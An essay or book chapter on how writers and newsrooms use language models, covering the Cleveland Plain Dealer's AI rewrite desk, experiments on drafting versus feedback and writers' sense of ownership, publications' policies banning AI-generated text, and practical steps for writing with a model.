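A language model can write the draft for an author, as a ghostwriter does, or comment on a draft the author has written, as an editor does, and the results differ. Writers can also use no generated text, as several newspapers and magazines told their contributors to do in 2026.

### A newsroom that starts from generated drafts

*In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) describes a job that the Plain Dealer, a newspaper in Cleveland, Ohio, and its website, Cleveland.com, have created around AI-generated drafts. The editor, Chris Quinn, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025, and Joshua Newman was doing the job by mid-January. Reporters gather the facts and send in their notes. An in-house version of ChatGPT, which the paper's parent company provides, turns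 the notes into an article, and Newman and the reporter both check it.

Leila Atassi, the editor in charge of the desk, said reporters still produce as many stories a week and now have time for an extra day in the field. One of them, Hannah Drown, covers a proposed land deal in a rural county where the state has been assembling farmland for industry. Atassi said the desk gave Drown time to sit with families at their kitchen tables and hear what the land means to them. Drown said that the desk's stories aren't exactly what she would have written, but that the arrangement works if she supplies the right notes.

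The extra day is the newsroom's own estimate. At the 40% saving in Noy and Zhang's experiment, a reporter would have to spend half the week writing to save a day. But the desk takes over more of the work than ChatGPT did in that experiment, so a reporter who used to write for two days could also save a day if preparing notes and checking drafts took no more than one. If the desk fills Newman's week, the newsroom saves time overall only when more than five reporters each save a day.

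Earlier tools in the same newsroom, which collected material online and helped with first drafts, had the opposite effect. Reporters ended up with more stories than they expected and spent more time typing than ever. Quinn said the aim this time is more reporting, and that he does not want to cut jobs or even publish more.

Atassi acknowledged that the model invents things, and the desk has found that quotations are the most likely to go wrong. This makes sense, because smoother wording improves almost any other part of a story but is an error in a quotation. According to another article in CJR, The New York Times published an editor's note after it printed an AI tool's summary of one man's views on Canadian politics as if they were his own words.

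Atassi says no error from the desk has reached publication, though some may have gone unnoticed. The evidence on newspapers in general is worse. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* used Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, and classed about 9% of newly published articles as partly or fully AI-generated. AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely to contain invented claims than human-written ones. Many of those articles may have been checked less carefully than Newman and the reporters check theirs, so the figure doesn't contradict Atassi's account, but it shows how much depends on the checking.

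Cleveland's best safeguard is that the reporter who gathered the facts also reads the draft. Newman can compare an article with the notes, but only the reporter can tell that something is missing from the notes, just as only the office manager knew about the rust in the pipes. The safeguard is weaker when a reporter forwards a press release or a meeting transcript to the desk. If nobody in the newsroom knows anything beyond what is in the document, the check can catch only places where the draft differs from it.

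Those stories carry a joint byline with the "Advance Local Express Desk", named after the parent company, while the desk's other stories carry only the reporter's name. Quinn compared AI to Microsoft Excel, which newspapers have never disclosed using. But a spreadsheet doesn't choose an article's opening, emphasis or wording, and readers usually assume that the person named in the byline did. They also can't tell from the words "Express Desk" that AI was used. Few newspapers are more open. The national study found only five disclosures in 100 articles that the detector had flagged.

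Quinn praised the desk in a letter to readers and criticised journalism schools for not encouraging students to embrace AI. Phil Lewis, an editor at HuffPost, replied that an editor who wants to remove writing from reporters' work should resign. The American Press Institute praised Quinn's openness but said he had not explained how AI improves the journalism. Gina Chua, who works on journalism and AI at the City University of New York, thinks AI is a better editor than writer but can handle simple stories adequately, especially if a person reads them before publication.

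In April 2026, Mahadevan and Holan reported in the newsletter of Poynter, a journalism institute, that Cleveland.com had begun posting videos, including one with a talking cartoon building, without disclosing that they were made with AI. Quinn told an Axios reporter that the paper lacked the resources to make them any other way. This argument differs from the one for the rewrite desk, because the videos add output without freeing anyone to do more reporting.

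Quinn has also suggested giving the rewrite job to reporters straight out of college, so that they learn what makes a good story. They would see a lot of notes become articles, and Lira and colleagues' experiments with cover letters suggest that people can pick up style from good examples. But the graduates would be checking articles generated from other people's notes about events they hadn't witnessed, so they would get little practice at noticing what is missing. They would get more if they also went out to report some of the stories, or wrote some by hand before seeing the generated version.

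### When the person writes first

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, compared a model that drafts with a model that comments. Experts and non-experts wrote advertising copy without help, with the model as a "ghostwriter" that produced most of the text, or with the model as a "sounding board" that gave feedback on what they had written. Chen and Chan then ran the advertisements on social media and measured their quality by the number of clicks.

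Non-experts wrote better advertisements when they used the model as a sounding board, and their copy became more like the experts'. Using it as a ghostwriter gave no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse. Chen and Chan attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first version seen.

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, by contrast, strong writers kept their high grades when ChatGPT wrote most of the text. The results may differ because the two studies measured success differently. A grader has to read a press release to the end, but someone scrolling through social media can ignore even a competent advertisement.

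The size of the model's contributions matters too. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) had 131 people write argumentative texts with no AI, with next-sentence suggestions, and with next-paragraph suggestions. The sentence suggestions made no significant difference. The paragraph suggestions improved the writing and let people write more words in the same time, especially those who didn't write regularly. People also felt somewhat less ownership of the text and less satisfaction with it when they had help.

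The evidence favours writing first more consistently for writers' sense of ownership than for quality. *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a training module, summarises three recent experiments on the subject. In the first, by Gero and colleagues, 253 people wrote a short argumentative essay in one of four ways. One group outlined the essay unaided, had a model turn the outline into a finished draft, and edited the result. The AI-drafted essays scored highest by a wide margin, but the people who had supplied their own outlines attributed 56.9% of the text and 26.9% of the ideas to the AI.

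Those people may have been right about the ideas. An essay of 200 to 300 words needs reasons and examples that a short outline leaves out, so the model has to supply them. Writers who give the model an outline therefore hand over some of the planning, as do writers who ask for the whole text.

People who edited an AI draft changed it more than other participants changed their own prose, yet about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences survived. That is very little editing. A 250-word essay contains 246 overlapping five-word sequences, and a tenth of that is about 25. Changing one word in the middle of a text breaks five sequences, so five scattered one-word changes would be enough. The experiment was also limited, because the essays had no consequences for the writers and a single question measured ownership.

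In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues had 269 professionals do a short writing task from their own occupation. Some wrote without AI, some copied and pasted what the AI produced, and some wrote a draft by hand and then used AI to refine it. Those who drafted first felt as much ownership as those who wrote without AI. Those who copied and pasted felt much less ownership, found the work less meaningful and were less confident in their ability to do it.

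Immediately after the task, the people who had copied and pasted were the most satisfied of the three groups. After a later task without AI, they were the least satisfied and enjoyed it least. A writer who chooses an arrangement by how it feels at the time may therefore prefer the one that leaves them least satisfied later. However, copying and pasting is the extreme case, and the experiment can't show how someone who heavily edited a generated draft would have felt.

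The third experiment tested whether ownership affects what people do. Chi and colleagues had people reflect on their personal goals. Some then wrote their goals themselves, and others retyped goals that an AI had written from their reflections. The AI's goals were much better written. Two weeks later, 72.8% of the people who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of the others. Ownership, measured before anyone had a chance to act, accounted for about a third of the difference.

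People presumably care more about their own goals than about most of what they write at work, so the effect may be smaller for a project plan or a report. It is still a reason for people to write first when they will have to carry out what the text proposes. The swapped conditions in the brain-activity study also weakly support writing first.

Furze makes a related case, drawing on Anne Lamott, an American author known for defending terrible first drafts. He argues that writing a bad draft yourself gets tangled ideas onto the page and exposes gaps in what you know, while a bad generated draft only supplies text. He adds that no writing teacher he has met would have students ask a friend to write a whole draft for them to tidy up, except as an editing exercise.

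### How to ask for criticism

A model asked to "improve" a rough draft often replaces it. *Write the bad first draft yourself* suggests a prompt that asks the model to keep the writer's sentences where they work, to show each change with a short reason, and to point out missing material without writing it. The writer can then accept or reject each change.

Suppose the volunteer who edits the village newsletter had begun by typing this about the hardware shop:

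> Pask's shuts Sat 29 May, 41 yrs. Ron can't do the ladder any more. Everything half price from Monday. Key machine going to the post office.

If the volunteer asked the model for a finished paragraph, it would probably include something about the heart of the village. The volunteer could instead ask for a list of questions a reader would still have. The list might include which Monday, who Ron is (for people who have just moved in), and whether anyone has a story about being helped in the shop. The volunteer knows which Monday, and the last question could bring back the story about the hinge. Answering would take the volunteer a minute, and the new details would come from someone who knows the shop.

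This works only if the rough version has enough content. According to the training module, someone who writes three bullet points and hands them over has in effect asked for a generated draft. This fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that giving the model bullet points was barely better than giving it only an agreement score.

Different writers will want the model to comment on different things. Academics who want to keep control of the planning might prefer comments on wording to suggestions for arguments, and creative writers might prefer the reverse.

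### One assistant or two

A model that only comments can still make different people's writing more alike. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people wrote two short essays, one argumentative and one creative, in about five minutes each. One group had no AI, another had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and a third had both models in separate roles. For argumentative essays, one model raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. For creative essays, one commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure.

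The assistants could see the essay as it developed. They were told to offer suggestions, not solutions, and to use at most 50 words per message. A model extracted three to five key points from each finished essay, and the researchers measured how similar the points were across writers.

| Help | Gain in quality over no AI (scale of 1 to 5) | Similarity of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.735 |
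| One assistant | 0.33 | 0.748 |
| Two assistants | 0.23 | 0.737 |

Help from one assistant made the ideas slightly more alike than those of people without AI. With two assistants, the ideas were about as varied as without any. The difference in quality between one assistant and two could be due to chance.

The case for a second assistant is weaker than the table suggests. Similarity differed by only 0.011 between the groups with one and two assistants. When the researchers shuffled the essays between those two groups at random, a gap at least that large appeared 6.5% of the time. They also changed two things at once, adding a second model and giving each a special role, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. A writer who asked one chatbot for counterarguments and then, separately, for comments on the evidence might get the same benefit. Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced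 usable essays, and GPT-5.2 graded them, though its grades agreed fairly well with those of two people.

People with two assistants were also the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and they found the help less useful than people with one did. One participant said that the suggestions popping up from each assistant in turn were distracting and left them less sure of their direction. But people with one assistant were the least confident that they could write well alone, while people with two were closer in confidence to those without AI.

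In a separate experiment on mathematics, Kumar and colleagues tested whether people learn from an assistant that comments on their answers. After answering a problem, some people discussed it with a tutor based on GPT-5.2, instructed to give hints and encouragement instead of the solution. They later solved about 59% of similar problems unaided, compared with 42% for people who had no help. Adding two simulated classmates who made mistakes raised the figure to 65%, but this gain could be due to chance. Unlike the people who copied answers in the fraction experiments, these people had to attempt each problem before getting help.

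The participants had less trust in the classmate who made arithmetic slips than in the one who misunderstood the concepts. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because arithmetic slips are easier to see. If so, people may also trust a model's comments too much when the mistakes are conceptual, so a writer who asks for criticism has to check it too.

### Publications that refuse generated text

In August 2026 the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller acknowledged using AI for an opinion article in the Wall Street Journal. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* that Druckenmiller told a journalist he now writes everything with AI, for the same reason he uses a calculator for mathematics. Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's editorial page, defended publishing the article and said it would be dishonest to pretend that contributors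 never use such tools. Semafor reports in *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) that the Journal cares more about whether an essay reflects its author's genuine opinion than whether the author used AI.

Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the future of journalism, then contacted opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers. None of those who responded would follow the Journal's example. The Los Angeles Times lets outside contributors use AI for research and reporting but not for generated text. USA Today allows AI only for basic spelling and grammar checks. Chris Jones of the Chicago Tribune wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans". Abu-Fadel's article about the survey began as an AI-generated draft, as a note at the end discloses.

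The Journal's test sounds reasonable but is hard to apply, because an author can sincerely endorse a text that overstates their view, as Röttger and colleagues' experiment showed. If an editor asked "Is this your opinion?", such an author would honestly say yes.

The best argument for the Journal is that newspapers have never required people to write their own opinion articles. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, points out that ghostwriters write many of the articles published under the names of politicians, executives and charity leaders. Helen Jung, an editor at the Oregonian, found it hard to justify stopping ordinary contributors from polishing their prose with AI when officials have staff to polish theirs. She still objects to AI producing the argument or the draft.

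However, the comparison with ghostwriting is limited because thousands of human ghostwriters have different habits and opinions, while most people who generate a draft use one of a few models. If many contributors use these models, an opinion page could become more uniform even if every article reflects its author's sincere view.

Another objection to generated text concerns responsibility. *The American Conservative's AI Writing Policy* (Mills and Russo, 2026) argues that journalists can be responsible for a whole article only if they write all of it. That includes the background paragraphs, because a routine search for context sometimes turns up a fact that changes the story. The magazine accepts AI for research but not generated prose.

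The doctors who signed off faulty replies to patients support part of this argument, since signing a draft didn't ensure that they had thought it through. But the argument goes too far if it means that nobody can answer for words they didn't write. Editors answer for reporters' articles every day, and a Cleveland reporter who checks a generated story against what they saw has engaged with the facts. Readers, however, can't tell a carefully checked draft from an unread one.

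The New Atlantis, a journal about science and technology, is stricter than most. It will not publish any text that AI has generated or modified, and Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026) reports that this includes grammar fixes. The editors will presume that anything that reads like AI is AI unless the author proves otherwise. Neely's *Human authorship is becoming a premium product* (2026) reports that they want readers to hear a person speaking, and that they are also receiving far more submissions. Before ChatGPT, the journal received fewer than ten unsolicited submissions in a typical month. In July 2026 it received 83, and a growing share showed signs of AI. The editors also found that a few pieces they had already published began partly as AI drafts.

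As with job posts, submissions that take less effort to write take up their readers' time. A ban may discourage some of these submissions. But presuming that smooth or familiar prose is AI-generated can hurt authors who write that way, and the editors say they owe no explanation when they doubt someone.

### What the bans cover and how editors enforce them

Publications disagree about which parts of writing AI may help with. Christianity Today (2026) forbids writers to use it for pitching, outlining, arguing or phrasing, and tells them to ask their editors instead. It also bans Grammarly, though it allows ordinary spell-checkers. The *AI policy* of In the Library with the Lead Pipe, a library journal, permits AI for brainstorming and outlining but rejects manuscripts if authors used it for anything more. A publication that mainly worries about generated prose can reasonably allow AI for outlining,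 but one that wants the thinking to be the author's has to rule it out before then, because a model's ideas can affect an essay even when the author writes every sentence.

Some publications rely on disclosure. The Yale Review's *Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence* asks writers to explain how they used AI if generated material appears prominently. The science magazine Undark's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* also requires disclosure of any generated text, but the magazine will not invite contributors back if AI produced a substantial part of their work. Current Affairs commits to remaining "handmade" in *Why We’re Banning AI*.

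Bans can also cover asking AI for criticism. CJR reports that The New York Times told its freelancers not to submit anything that had been generated, modified or enhanced by AI tools, or entered into them. A freelancer who wrote every word but pasted the article into a chatbot for comments would break that rule.

Editors have few reliable ways to enforce any of this. Abu-Fadel reports that the Denver Post screens letters and columns with an AI detector, but its editorial page editor is certain the paper has unknowingly published AI-written material. Jung has tried detectors at the Oregonian and doesn't find them especially reliable. Christianity Today acknowledges that detectors make mistakes and promises to assume the best of its writers.

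Detectors at least suggest how common AI-generated opinion articles are. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* ran a month of guest articles from three national newspapers through the detector Pangram. Pangram labelled 50 of the 310 articles (16%) as at least partly AI-generated, including 10 that it rated at least 80% AI.

Pangram says that it wrongly flags 0.01% of human-written texts. At that rate, a journal with 83 submissions a month would wrongly flag about one every ten years, compared with about ten a year at an error rate of 1%. Pangram's figure doesn't show how often it flags articles that authors wrote themselves and then had a model correct for grammar. A journal that accepts AI editing would want a different result for those articles than one that forbids it.

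Neely expects human writing to become a product that people pay extra for, and recommends that most organisations set a standard instead of a ban. Each organisation would decide which documents should carry a person's own voice, tell clients which ones do, and make sure that the person named as author either wrote the text or can defend every line. The editors of The New Atlantis want a norm that everyone shares, and worry that only an elite will get human writing.

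### Choosing an arrangement

A generated draft suits routine texts with a known purpose and a familiar form, when the writer can easily check the facts and can finish sooner by reading, checking and editing the draft than by writing from scratch. Examples include notices, simple news stories based on a reporter's notes, and reference entries that software can test. Generated drafts also suit people who can judge a language better than they can write it.

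Writing first and then asking the model for criticism suits texts the writer will have to defend or act on, such as an opinion article, a plan or a difficult reply to a patient. It also suits people still learning to write that kind of text. Chen and Chan's results suggest that experts should be particularly wary of letting the model draft, at least when the text has to stand out.

Writing without generated text suits publications that require it, practice pieces, and personal letters whose readers want to hear from the writer. People disagree about the letters. Most of Baumler and colleagues' participants would rather edit a generated draft, even for vows and eulogies.

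Nobody has tested the following steps together, and some of the findings behind them come from small studies. Steps one, five, six and seven apply whenever a model writes or changes any of the text.

1. **List what the text has to say, and how strongly, before opening the chatbot.** Röttger and colleagues found that the less writers supplied, the more the generated text changed how readers saw them.
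2. **Write a rough version of anything you will have to defend.** Lee and colleagues' participants who drafted by hand and then used AI felt as much ownership as those who had no AI.
3. **Ask for questions and objections before asking for sentences.** Feedback improved non-experts' advertisements in Chen and Chan's experiment, while a ghostwriter did not. If variety matters, ask for two kinds of comment separately, though Kumar and colleagues' evidence for this is weak.
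4. **If you do ask for a full draft, look for a wrong premise first and drop the draft if you find one.** The slowest clinicians in Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues' study started from a draft and then replaced nearly all of it.
5. **Check the draft against the list, one fact at a time, and check quotations against the recording.** Fox and colleagues' models found more omissions when they listed the facts and looked for each one, and the Cleveland desk found that quotations are the likeliest to be wrong.
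6. **Add what only you know.** In Chakrabarty and colleagues' tests, models were worst at adding specific detail.
7. **Make the last corrections yourself, or have the model mark its changes.** Claude Haiku reversed a student's judgement when its instructions were to fix the grammar, and Baumler and colleagues found that small errors and odd punctuation were part of what made a text sound like its writer.
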